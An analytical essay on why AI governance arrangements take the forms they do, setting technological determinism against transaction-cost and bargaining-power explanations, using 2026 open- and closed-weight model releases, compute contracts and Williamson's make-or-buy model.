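# Technological determinism versus contractual choice in the organisation of AI governance

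## What is being explained, and how the two explanations could be told apart

AI governance covers the laws that states pass about artificial intelligence and the private arrangements that settle who owns an AI system, who may use it and who is responsible for what it does. There are two competing explanations for why these arrangements take the form they do. One is that, because of how the technology works, hardly any other arrangement could last. The other is that the arrangements are bargains, and the firms and governments that made them could have made different ones.

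Two models from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the disagreement, because they had about the same measured ability but their developers released them on opposite terms. Anthropic, an American developer, offers Claude Fable 5.1 only as a service, so customers send it requests over the internet and never hold a copy. In early November the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3.1 Pro online for anyone to download and run independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two on a common index of test scores and found them level on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download, 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released.

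### Computing power, models and access

An AI model of this sort is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output improves. Engineers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Frontier compute is the stock of specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run the most capable models.

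Running a model leaves its weights unchanged. The chips read the weights and compute an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a single user, this takes far less hardware than training did. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running Muse Spark Open, a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Serving millions of people takes many more chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Someone who downloads a strong model does not have to pay for training but still needs scarce chips to offer it to the public.

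When a developer sells access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on machines that it controls. It can charge by the token, refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. A developer that releases them gives up most of those powers and cannot take the file back. When Moonshot released the weights of an earlier model, Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* pointed out that almost anyone with a current rack of AI chips could run it and charge for it. Open source also requires the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe.

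Developers can also combine the two ways of reaching users. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A download can also carry conditions. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires companies that take in more than $20 million a month to obtain a separate licence before they put the model into products, and it limits every user to a list of acceptable uses, according to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, so the terms as written may differ a good deal from how the licence works in practice.

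### Three things in need of explanation

A governance form is an arrangement that determines who owns, controls, may use and is accountable for an AI system or the computing power behind it. These arrangements exist at several levels, and an explanation that works at one level may fail at another.

Control of compute is the most physical of them. A developer can build its own data centres, rent capacity from a cloud company for years ahead, or use publicly owned machines. Mozilla cites a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released the weights, data and code together. This shows that public ownership is possible for some models, but not that it would work at the frontier, where models need much more hardware.

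The organisation of deployment, meaning how a finished model reaches its users and on what terms, also needs explaining. Hardware determines less of this. The cost of training may limit who can produce a model's weights, but it does not determine whether the producer publishes them.

The remaining level is public rules. Governments can attach duties to the sale of chips or to a model's training, release or particular uses, or leave any of these unregulated. Mozilla recounts that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A believer in choice will say that Washington had two workable options and chose one. A determinist can answer that only one was workable, because a ban in one country would have achieved little while Chinese developers kept publishing. The debate alone does not show which of them is right.

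### The rival views

Technological determinism, as a view about governance, holds that technology fixes how people organise and govern an activity, so that other arrangements cannot last. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Few scholars now accept the label, and critics use it more often than adherents. A weaker view, technological constraint, is easier to defend. It holds that technology rules out some arrangements and makes others harder to sustain, without selecting a single one.

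Contractual choice is the view that organisation results from agreements among parties who had workable alternatives. The definition specifies workable alternatives because a signature alone does not show that the signer had any. The view applies most directly to private contracts, such as a cloud lease or a software licence. In a looser sense, it extends to political bargains and treaties, where the parties are legislators or states and nobody can take a defaulter to an ordinary court.

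People who argue that AI is inevitable often combine two claims that need separate support. One is that somebody will develop a given capability whatever any single firm or state decides. The other is that, once developed, the capability will end up under one particular form of control. The dispute over governance forms is about the second claim, which does not follow from the first. For example, the companies behind Kimi and Fable, based in different countries, reached the same measured level about two months apart. This is at least mild evidence that the capability would have arrived without either of them, yet they released it in opposite ways. The first claim does not follow from the second either, because one could hold that nobody has to build a certain system, but that whoever does build it will have to organise the work in one particular way.

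The two claims are easy to confuse because competition appears in the arguments for both. Rivals that push each other to build may also push each other towards the same form of organisation, but this further assumes that competition eliminates every other form, which needs its own evidence.

### Williamson's test

The economist Oliver Williamson addressed the same dispute when he asked why firms make some components themselves and buy others. The commonsense answer was technology. The standard example was iron and steel making, which were supposedly joined under one owner to save heat. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) replied that technology fully determines organisation only if one technology is decisively superior to all others and implies a unique form of organisation. He thought the first condition was rare and the second even rarer.

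Williamson's method was to hold the technology constant and compare forms of organisation. If a firm saves on transport when its supplier sits next door, that is a reason for the two plants to be neighbours. It does not explain why one company should own both, because an independent supplier could build on the same spot. Williamson looked for the explanation in transaction costs, the costs of planning, agreeing, monitoring, adapting and enforcing an arrangement. On this account, technology only "delimits the set of feasible modes", and something else determines which of them is chosen. Likewise, the feasible set of AI governance forms consists of the forms that a given state of technology permits. Two decades later, *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?* (2005) still described the firm as a mode of governance rather than, in technological terms, a device for turning inputs into outputs.

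The evidence that AI meets the first of the two conditions is mixed. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 on its capabilities index and Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from Moonshot, a score of 148, yet it estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many operations to train. Part of that difference may come from progress in methods, since Kimi K2.5 came out five months later, and Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. There seems to be more than one way to reach a given capability, but all the known ways use large numbers of specialised chips.

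The second condition plainly fails for deployment, because anyone can download Muse Spark Open or pay one of several hosting companies for access to the same weights through an interface. It is less obvious whether the condition fails for control of compute, because training a frontier model takes far more than two desktop computers, and the scale of the equipment may well exclude many owners.

How plausible determinism looks also depends on how finely one describes a form. It looks hard to refute if the description is as broad as "A company decided how to release the model", which is true of both Fable and Kimi, but very hard to defend if the description includes licence clauses. A determinist claim has content only if it names the arrangements it rules out.

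### Bargaining power, and what each view predicts

Williamson opened his book by setting his approach against three older explanations of economic institutions: technology, class interests and monopoly power. People arguing about AI tend to consider only technology as the alternative. But an arrangement that the technology doesn't require may still leave one party little choice. A young developer that can get chips from only one cloud company may have to sign whatever that company offers, even though other contracts are feasible. Critics of transaction cost economics have long complained that it neglects power in this way, by treating the arrangement that survives as the one that saves costs for everybody.

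The views lead to different expectations.

| View | Models of equal capability | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Technological determinism | The same form everywhere | Forms change when capability changes, and only then |
| Technological constraint | Different forms, all inside the feasible set | Capability moves the limits; movement within them has other causes |
| Contractual choice | Different forms, according to the parties' aims and transaction costs | Forms can change while capability stays the same |
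| Bargaining power | Different forms, according to who can walk away | Forms change when scarcity or dependence shifts |

If governance arrangements differ between equally capable AI systems, that counts against technological determinism. It does not establish contractual choice, because unequal power between the parties could also produce those differences. Distinguishing choice from unequal power requires knowing what other offers the weaker party had and whether the terms changed when its options improved.

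Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026 without the weights, then made a version downloadable on 15 October after further training to make the model harder to misuse (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Lambert estimates that this safety training lowered the model's score on a standard index by about one point. The form of release therefore changed without any gain in capability, as the choice view predicts.

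A determinist could fairly reply that the form may depend on a model's distance from the frontier. A few days before the download, Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed, so Muse Spark may have become safe or cheap to give away because something better existed. The general pattern lends this some support. By Mozilla's count, the four highest-scoring models on one index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. But such a lag would also appear if companies sold their best product and gave away their second best to win users, so the lag alone cannot decide between the two explanations.

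Muse Wonder is harder for the determinist to explain when compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary. Lambert judged Muse Wonder similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index against 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the figures that Willison reports. Within about a month, Meta held back a model of roughly this strength and Moonshot gave one away, so capability at that level did not compel Moonshot to keep its model secret.

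### Why the comparison is hard to make cleanly

Two models with equal scores may still differ in the capabilities that matter. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before it released the weights. Kimi may therefore be weaker than Fable at hacking, the ability that would give a developer reason to keep a model closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models in general trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is more than their overall lag. Williamson noted that describing the technology as chosen first and the form afterwards makes the explanation easier, but that in practice people choose the two together. Moonshot appears to have fitted the model to the form of release, and when a developer does this, we cannot treat capability as fixed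 when comparing forms.

There are also few cases, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier. They watch one another closely, and a change of mind at one of them can look like a trend. Comparing models within one company, Alibaba, at least removes differences of country and ownership. In Epoch AI's data, its Qwen3-Max, available only through an interface, scores 145, and a Qwen3 model with downloadable weights from two months earlier scores 146, with widely overlapping margins of error. But Qwen3-Max took about three times as much computation to train, and Alibaba may have kept it closed because it expected the model to turn out better than it did.

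A snapshot of variety does not refute determinism, the view that other arrangements cannot last, because competition may remove the variety later. It is unclear how long the variety would have to last to count against determinism. Open and closed models have coexisted for almost four years, counting from Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023, the first entry in Lambert's timeline of major open releases. Meta has moved in both directions in that period, from the downloadable Llama models to Muse Spark, which it offered only through an interface in April 2026, and back to downloads in October. That does not look like steady selection of a single form, although four years is short compared with the life of most industries.

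The hardest confounder is that capability and bargaining power tend to rise together. A developer whose model improves becomes harder for its customers to replace and more attractive to cloud companies. If it then closes the model or wins better terms for its chips, the sequence of events fits both the determinist explanation, based on capability, and the explanation based on bargaining power. Separating them requires a case where one factor changes without the other, such as a developer that gains a second chip supplier while its models stay the same, or one whose models improve while it remains equally dependent on a single supplier.

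## Economic theory: organisation as a choice among contracts

A developer's dependence on its chip supplier comes partly from what each has already invested in dealing with the other. Economists who study contracts have a theory of how such dependence builds up and when it leads a firm to own what it used to buy. The theory began with the question of why firms exist.

### Why firms exist

Economists in the 1930s usually described prices as coordinating production. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that prices do not coordinate work inside a company. A worker moves between departments because a manager gives an order, not because relative prices have changed. Coase treated the firm and the market as alternative ways of coordinating the same production, and asked why people sometimes use one and sometimes the other.

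Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of those contracts with a single one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The further ahead a buyer tries to plan, the less it can say about what it will want, so a long contract sets limits and leaves the buyer to decide the details later. For example, a developer that reserves computing power for five years can hardly know what sort of model it will be training in the fifth. Coase thought there was no sharp line between a firm and a purchase in which the buyer directs the seller's resources.

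He also mentioned in passing that a weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. The weaver could therefore use a mill's power without taking a job with its owner. A developer that rents chips in another company's data centre has a similar arrangement.

Coase did not explain why market costs are high for some transactions and low for others, and without such an explanation the theory can account for anything. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) conceded that one can always find some transaction cost to explain an arrangement after the fact. He added that showing a cost is large proves nothing unless the cost differs between forms of organisation. In his own work, he tried to identify in advance which features of a transaction make these costs differ.

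### How trading partners become dependent

Williamson began with two assumptions about people, bounded rationality and opportunism. Bounded rationality means that they try to act rationally but have a limited ability to foresee events and work out how to respond. Opportunism is "self-interest seeking with guile", which includes lying and cheating but more often means withholding or distorting information. He assumed only that some people are opportunistic some of the time and that others cannot easily tell beforehand who they are.

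Both assumptions are necessary to explain why contracts are difficult. If people had unlimited foresight, they could write a contract that covered every eventuality, and opportunism would do no harm. If they were perfectly honest, a short clause would cover anything they had not foreseen, with each side promising to disclose what it knew and to do whatever was best for the two together.

Even then, the parties can end the relationship if neither has much to lose. Williamson therefore gave most weight to asset specificity, the value an investment loses if its owner has to move it to another use or partner. Asset specificity does not depend on whether accountants treat a cost as fixed. A general-purpose lorry is a fixed cost, but its owner can sell it or use it to serve another customer. Training that is useful to only one employer may appear in the accounts as a variable cost, yet its value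 is lost when the worker leaves.

Specific investment weakens competition after a contract has been signed. Many suppliers may compete for the original contract, but once the winner has built equipment for the buyer and learned how the buyer works, its rivals can no longer compete on equal terms. The buyer cannot replace the supplier cheaply, and the supplier cannot find another buyer who will pay as much. Williamson called this the fundamental transformation. It makes hold-up possible, where one partner uses the other's dependence to extract better terms. Even a change that would benefit both may come late or not at all, because each expects the other to haggle over the gain.

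Tadelis and Williamson (2012) argue in *Transaction Cost Economics* that dependence causes the trouble only when the contract has gaps, something happens that it did not provide for, the stakes are large enough to tempt a partner to insist on the letter of the agreement, and the courts cannot settle the matter quickly and well. A multi-year contract for AI computing power is likely to meet most of these conditions, because competing developers overtake one another within months.

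Common ownership helps because a manager can order a change that independent companies would have to negotiate. Tadelis and Williamson give the example of Boeing, which relied on outside suppliers for its 787 airliner more than it ever had before. The suppliers were preoccupied with their own problems, and serious delays followed. In 2009 Boeing relieved the problem by buying the company that made the fuselage. But a division that cannot lose its customer has less reason to keep its costs down than an independent supplier, and large organisations are prone to bureaucracy.

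### The make-or-buy model

Williamson put these considerations into a model of a firm that needs a fixed quantity of a component and can either make it or buy it. In the model, k measures how specific the necessary assets are, and ΔG(k) is the governance cost of making the component minus the governance cost of buying it. This difference is positive when k is zero, because making the component adds bureaucracy and there is no dependence to guard against. It falls as k rises, because the difficulty of adapting grows faster in a contract between dependent partners than within one firm.

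ΔC(k) is the corresponding difference in production cost. Williamson assumed it is also positive, since an outside supplier can combine orders from many customers and produce on a larger scale. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the component becomes more unusual and fewer other customers want one like it. The firm should buy the component if ΔG + ΔC is positive and make it in-house if the sum is negative.

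Suppose, as an invented example, that k runs from 0 to 10, with ΔG = 12 − 3k and ΔC = 10 − k. Then ΔG + ΔC = 22 − 4k.

| Specificity, k | ΔG | ΔC | Sum | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 22 | Buy |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Buy |
| 5 | −3 | 5 | 2 | Buy |
| 5.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | No difference |
| 7 | −9 | 3 | −6 | Own |
| 10 | −18 | 0 | −18 | Own |

Based on governance costs alone, the firm would switch from buying to owning at k = 4. When production costs are included, it switches only at k = 5.5. At k = 5 the firm still buys, because owning would save 3 in governance costs but add 5 in production costs.

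Because ΔC is never negative, a firm in this model never chooses ownership for production cost alone. Williamson argued that even in an industry with enormous plants, a firm could always build one of the most efficient size and sell the surplus, including to its rivals. If it can't sell the surplus, the likely reason is that rivals are afraid to depend on a competitor, which is a contracting problem. The argument depends on the firm being able to raise the money for a full-sized plant, which many AI developers cannot do. Still, large economies of scale may limit the number of big data centres without determining who owns each one.

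The point at which owning becomes cheaper also depends on the firm's size. A larger firm can achieve more economies of scale from its own orders, so ΔC falls, while governance costs grow with the quantity it handles. Suppose the firm in the example doubles its needs, ΔG becomes 24 − 6k and ΔC falls to 6 − 0.6k. The switch to owning then comes at about k = 4.5 instead of 5.5. A developer that started by renting could therefore find it cheaper to own simply because it had grown, even if the technology had not changed.

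When k is close to the switching point, the two forms cost nearly the same. Williamson expected some firms there to make and others to buy, with all of them dissatisfied, and he allowed that accidents of history might decide which firms did which. In this range, his theory predicts that firms using the same technology will differ in whether they make or buy.

### Four kinds of specificity in computing power

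Williamson was writing about factories, but his four kinds of asset specificity apply fairly well to data centres and chips, and not all of them are reasons for ownership.

Site specificity arises when two stages of production are next to each other and both are expensive to move. Williamson expected a single owner in most such cases, because the neighbours have to deal with each other for as long as the plants last. A data centre that draws its electricity from a power station next door fits this description closely if it lacks a strong connection to the wider grid. If it can buy from other generators over the grid, it depends much less on its neighbour. The data centre's chips are easier to move than the building or its power supply, so the case for a single owner of the site does not automatically extend to them.

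Physical specificity comes from the design of the equipment. Williamson's example was a die, a tool for shaping a particular component. The buyer can own the die and let manufacturers compete to use it. If the chosen manufacturer becomes difficult, the buyer can take the die to another. Likewise, a developer that wants a chip designed for its own models can own the design and pay another company to make the chip. This protects the developer less if the design suits only one manufacturer's process. Standard chips that run many developers' models pose less of a problem, although software written for one kind of chip can tie a developer to that chip's maker.

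Human specificity develops as people learn on the job. General skills do not count, however valuable, because other employers would pay for them too. An engineer who understands how to train large models can take that knowledge to any developer, but knowing how one cluster of machines tends to fail is worth much less elsewhere. The theory predicts that firms will hire people with such specific knowledge as employees rather than contractors. It also predicts that common ownership becomes more likely if the people who train models and the people who run the machines must constantly adjust to one another.

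The remaining kind, dedicated assets, may be the most important for rented computing power. These are general-purpose assets that a supplier buys only because it expects to sell a great deal to one customer. A cloud company that fills a data centre with standard chips for a single developer could rent them to others, but perhaps not all at once or at the same price. Williamson thought that the partners in such cases would rarely consider common ownership and predicted that they would instead extend their relationship until both had something to lose. They may prefer a larger total risk if it is more evenly shared. A take-or-pay commitment, in which a customer promises to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, exposes the developer to a loss, just as the data centre exposes the supplier to one. Actual contracts for frontier computing power could be used to test Williamson's prediction.

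Tadelis and Williamson later added brand names and timing to the list. Timing matters for AI because chips that arrive six months late may be of little use to a developer whose competitors already have theirs. Since one data centre can combine several kinds of specificity, the theory may imply different arrangements for its parts, such as one owner for the building and power supply but a long contract for the use of the chips.

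### Whether asset specificity is just technology

Some contractual theories of the firm still explain organisation mainly by technology. One uses the example of workers who lift cargo into a lorry together. Nobody can measure what each contributes, so somebody has to watch for slacking, and the firm arises from this need for a monitor. *Economic Change and the Boundaries of the Firm* (1988) called this an "economic reincarnation of technological determinism", because the given production technology makes the teamwork necessary. Williamson thought such inseparable tasks were too small to explain large companies, and the largest team of this kind that he knew of was a symphony orchestra. Training a model may look like a larger inseparable task, since thousands of chips work on a single calculation, but it requires one party to control the chips during the training run, and a party that rents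 them can do that as well as one that owns them.

Englander, in *Technology and Oliver Williamson's economics* (1988), made the same complaint about Williamson himself. He argued that site and physical specificity are technological on any definition, and that human specificity is too, because it comes from learning by doing, which economists normally treat as a way of lowering production costs. Firms cope with bounded rationality by using blueprints, product codes and specialised vocabulary, all of which Englander also counted as technology. He also complained that Williamson hardly explained what he meant by the technology he was rejecting.

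Part of this depends on a very broad definition of technology, which Englander was willing to define as "knowledge about how to do things". On that definition, knowing how to write a contract is also a technology, so the claim that technology determines organisation no longer rules anything out. His point about sites and equipment is stronger. Engineering largely determines how far a data centre depends on a nearby power station, and in Williamson's model the value of k does much to determine who should own what.

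Williamson's best available answer follows from his concession that firms choose technology and organisation together, and so partly choose k. Tadelis and Williamson call asset specificity a design variable, since a firm can make a product less specialised if it accepts some loss of performance. Organisation can therefore influence technology. Williamson imagined a firm that makes a component at one plant but has to buy it for an identical plant in another region. The firm would choose a less specialised version for the second plant, where depending on a supplier would be more dangerous. A developer that rents from several cloud companies has a similar reason to write software that runs on several kinds of chip, even if it runs a little slower on each.

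The make-or-buy model cannot show how much freedom this gives. ΔG and ΔC show which form is cheaper at a given k, but choosing k would require knowing the full cost and the performance at every level under both forms. A developer that loses only slightly by using standard equipment has a real choice between owning and renting, but if specialised equipment is far better, engineering will have narrowed that choice before negotiations begin. Englander's objection weakens the idea that technology hardly matters, but it supports technological constraint better than determinism, because even a high k only makes one form more expensive than another.

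### Power or efficiency

The economist Stephen Marglin agreed with Williamson that technology does not explain why work is organised as it is, but he rejected efficiency as the explanation. In a 1974 essay, reprinted in shortened form as *Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production*, he argued that owners adopted the factory to gain control over workers.

Under the putting-out system that preceded factories, merchants supplied materials to families who spun and wove at home. When wages rose, many of these workers chose to work less, and some kept or sold part of the material. Parliament tried to help the merchants by setting a deadline for domestic woollen workers to return finished work, which was twenty-one days in 1749 and eight days from 1777. The laws were hard to enforce, and factories solved the problem by putting workers under supervision. Output rose, but Marglin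 argued that it rose because people worked more. He denied that factory discipline was efficient in the economist's sense of yielding more from the same effort.

He also did not accept that workers showed a preference for factories by taking jobs in them. Well into the nineteenth century, some 250,000 cotton weavers still worked at home for terrible pay, although factories paid more for the same work. Where workers had no such alternative, he wrote, the freedom to refuse a factory job was "the freedom to starve". Other ways of organising production would have had to be profitable for an organiser, and workers who controlled their own product did not need one.

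Coase had dismissed the desire for power as a reason firms exist. He reasoned that people who wanted to give orders for pleasure would have to pay to do so, whereas most bosses are paid. This does not answer Marglin's argument that employers wanted control because it was profitable.

Williamson replied more thoroughly, arguing that theft and slacking do more than move income from owners to workers. Firms avoid goods that are easy to steal and spend money on guards and inspections, and honest workers suffer when employers set wages on the assumption that everyone steals. To test Marglin's claim that workers could organise themselves just as well, he compared six ways of making pins, Adam Smith's example of the division of labour. He assumed the same equipment and a random sample of workers for each, and scored each system one or zero on eleven criteria, such as transport costs, care of equipment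 and response to unexpected events.

The system closest to the one Marglin favoured, in which each worker takes a batch of pins through every stage, came last with 4 points. Putting-out scored 5. Ordinary employment under a boss came first with 9, but a group of workers who jointly owned the workshop and worked under a leader scored 8. Williamson assigned these scores by reasoning, not measurement, and weighted all the criteria equally, though he acknowledged that their importance differs between industries. A gap of one point is too small to show that workers need a capitalist owner. He concluded only that efficient work requires some hierarchy and that hierarchy has little to do with who owns the firm.

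Marglin and Williamson also disagreed about the hand-mill. Marx had associated it with the feudal lord, but in Marglin's account the lords were trying to get rid of it. They forbade peasants to grind grain at home and made them use the lord's water-mill, where it was harder to hide the lord's share. Marglin considered the two kinds of mill technically equal and saw the ban as an exercise of power. Williamson objected that lords who wanted only to prevent cheating could have collected the hand-mills in one building and avoided the cost of new mills. He added that a comparison of the two mills had to include the costs of cheating and policing.

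Williamson complained that writers on power define it so loosely that it can explain virtually anything, a criticism other economists had made of transaction costs. But he did accept that Marglin's view would be supported if less efficient forms of organisation that concentrate power drove out more efficient forms that spread it. His own counterexample was the American meatpacker Gustavus Swift, who wanted to slaughter cattle in the West and send the meat east in refrigerated railway wagons. Railways refused to build the wagons, an association of them refused to carry Swift's, and local butchers organised boycotts. Swift won because his meat was good and cheap. Williamson admitted that a smaller gain in efficiency or better-organised opponents might have produced the opposite result. The case also concerns one business fighting others, so it is weak evidence on whether employers can impose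 a wasteful arrangement on workers who have no alternative.

In AI, a contract term would support Marglin's side if it raised the partners' combined costs but gave the stronger partner more control. A term that merely favours the stronger partner is not enough, because an efficient contract can still divide the gains very unequally.

### How much choice low cost leaves

Even if Williamson was right about efficiency, people may have had little choice. If competition ruins every firm that picks the more expensive form, managers must pick the cheaper one or go bankrupt. At k = 10 in the invented example, owning is cheaper by 18, so a manager would have to own, and would be no freer than one who must own for technical reasons. Williamson expected something like this in the long run. He thought that mistaken decisions to own could rarely last and that efficient forms would eventually replace inefficient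 ones, although powerful interests might delay them. A theory of contracts can therefore refute technological determinism and still lead to economic determinism.

How serious this is depends on how much the costs differ and how strong competition is. A mistake costs little near the switching point, and a company with large profits or patient investors can afford a bigger one. Managers are also boundedly rational, and may not be able to work out which form is cheapest until they have tried it. Williamson also acknowledged that organisations serve purposes other than economising. A developer might publish its model because its founders believe in openness, a motive the make-or-buy model does not include.

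Governments can also change which form is cheapest. Coase observed that a sales tax falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same transfers within a firm, so it encourages firms to grow. In the invented example, a tax that adds 3 to the cost of buying reduces the sum to 19 − 4k and moves the switching point from 5.5 to 4.75. A firm at k = 5 would now own what it used to buy, with the same technology. A rule that covered rented computing power but not a company's own machines would also push developers towards ownership. So even when competition forces a firm to take the cheapest form, the form it takes may still depend on a political decision.

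### Statutes and treaties

The political decision itself is harder to treat as a contract. Coase noted that a state imposes its plan on an industry, while firms arise voluntarily because they organise production more efficiently. A company can turn down a cloud provider's offer, but it can avoid a statute only by leaving the country. Legislators also bear few of the costs that a law creates, so they lack the firm's motive to find the cheapest arrangement, and a wasteful law has no competitor to displace it. Williamson's method of comparing workable alternatives still helps to evaluate laws, but his prediction that the cheaper form will tend to win is much less well supported for them.

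Treaties are somewhat closer to contracts, because a state can refuse to sign and can often withdraw. They have no ordinary court to enforce them, but Williamson believed that business partners rely mainly on safeguards they build themselves and only occasionally on judges. His idea of mutual exposure could therefore apply to states that each stand to lose something if the agreement fails. But a weak state may sign because a stronger one has left it no workable alternative, and a treaty on AI would affect many people whose governments took no part in it.

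Public licences fall between a contract and a statute. Some economists had proposed that governments auction the right to run a monopoly, such as a local utility, instead of regulating it. Williamson replied that if the winner has to make large specific investments in uncertain conditions, the government cannot easily replace it and will end up supervising it much as a regulator would. He thought auctions more promising for local airlines, because the government could own the terminals while the operators brought aircraft they could resell. By the same reasoning, a state that wanted private companies to run a public data centre could own the site and power supply and let the operators supply the chips, provided the chips kept some resale value. It could then change operators when a licence expired, which would be much harder if one company owned the whole data centre.

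## Theories of technological constraint, and models of a race

Williamson compared forms of organisation that could all work. A determinist is more interested in why some forms cannot work at all, and why a workable form may disappear because a rival has a more powerful one. The best arguments for technological constraint are about competition, especially between states, where no court or tax authority can protect an arrangement that puts its owner at a disadvantage.

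### Whether technology develops in a fixed order

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) divided Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill into two questions: whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether each stage imposes a particular social order. People who call AI inevitable often treat the two corresponding claims as one.

Heilbroner cautiously concluded that technologies develop in a set order. He thought that no society could reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. Inventors working independently often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier. Most advances are small steps, and nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom. Scientists also seem able to predict roughly what technology will be able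 to do in twenty-five or even fifty years, which would be difficult if inventions arrived at random.

Heilbroner explained the order in which technologies appear by two constraints: people cannot apply knowledge they do not have, and they cannot build what their industries are unable to make. Building a steam engine requires someone who can cast large iron cylinders accurately, and an economy based on steam requires many other industries to adapt their products to it. These capabilities depend on specialised firms and a large stock of capital, which both take time to build up. Heilbroner admitted that it is easy to mistake the actual order for a necessary one, and claimed only that the idea deserved further study.

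Heilbroner gave technology a narrower role in shaping society. Machinery determines what kind of workers are needed and how closely someone has to coordinate them. A craftsman with hand tools could work at home and choose his hours, but a factory hand had to be at work when the engine was running. Technology did not determine ownership in the same way. The Soviet Union had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner thought Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He could not tell whether computers would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but he was sure they would bring the technician and the bureaucrat. By the same reasoning, every frontier AI developer will need engineers who can run huge clusters of chips and managers to coordinate them, but their employer could be a company,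 a ministry or a foundation.

Heilbroner also thought determinism was a problem of a particular period. When market forces determine which inventions spread, technology looks like an outside force because nobody is directing it. He expected this to continue until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. If he was right, technology seems independent partly because governance is weak, so its apparent independence cannot be evidence that stronger governance is impossible.

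### Requiring a form and merely suiting it

Heilbroner's manager could work for almost any owner, but some technologies may allow less choice in how people organise them. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this possibility in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980). He distinguished technologies that require a particular form of authority from those that are only strongly compatible with one. By "require" he meant practical necessity, as a car requires wheels.

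Winner's clearest example was the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any state possessing one needs a strict chain of command, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. Solar power is compatible with local control but does not require it. Its advocates hoped it would encourage democracy because households and towns could run their own equipment, but he expected the result to depend on the hardware people chose and the institutions they built around it.

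Winner also distinguished conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. A railway may need a hierarchy of managers without the country needing an autocrat. But he doubted the two could always be kept apart. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, the risk of theft could lead governments to put workers and even ordinary citizens under surveillance, and once the plutonium existed, the case for surveillance would be hard to resist.

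A requirement may also hold only for a particular use. Winner was willing to accept Plato's view that a ship at sea needs a captain whom the crew obeys, but he pointed out that a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Similarly, an AI training run needs a single controller, but the finished weights do not, as the downloadable models from Moonshot and Meta show. The comparison with the bomb would become relevant if a model could help an amateur kill very large numbers of people. Even then, the requirement would come from that one ability, which a developer might be able to remove, and not from the model's general capability.

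Winner accepted that large technical systems usually have centralised management, but he thought the evidence showed more firmly that they are compatible with it than that they require it. He also noted that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Later, equipment, investment and habit make the original choice hard to reverse. Someone who studies AI after companies have built the data centres and signed the leases may therefore find that an earlier choice has become a real constraint.

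### Competition as the mechanism

Determinist claims differ on how far technology develops independently of what anyone wants and how strongly it shapes society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a strong form, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, and a weaker one that allows society to influence technology in return but still gives most weight to technical momentum. A person could also believe that governments decide which AI systems to fund and still think those systems will reorganise everything once they exist.

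Military-economic adaptationism is the theory that economic and military competition forces societies onto particular paths. It is one proposed explanation of why people cannot simply refuse a technology. Societies try out different technologies and ways of organising them, for many reasons. Some combinations produce more wealth or military strength than others. A society that rejects these combinations may be conquered, become dependent on a stronger neighbour, or copy that neighbour to avoid either outcome. The surviving arrangements eventually resemble one another, as if the technology had determined them, even though people made decisions at every stage.

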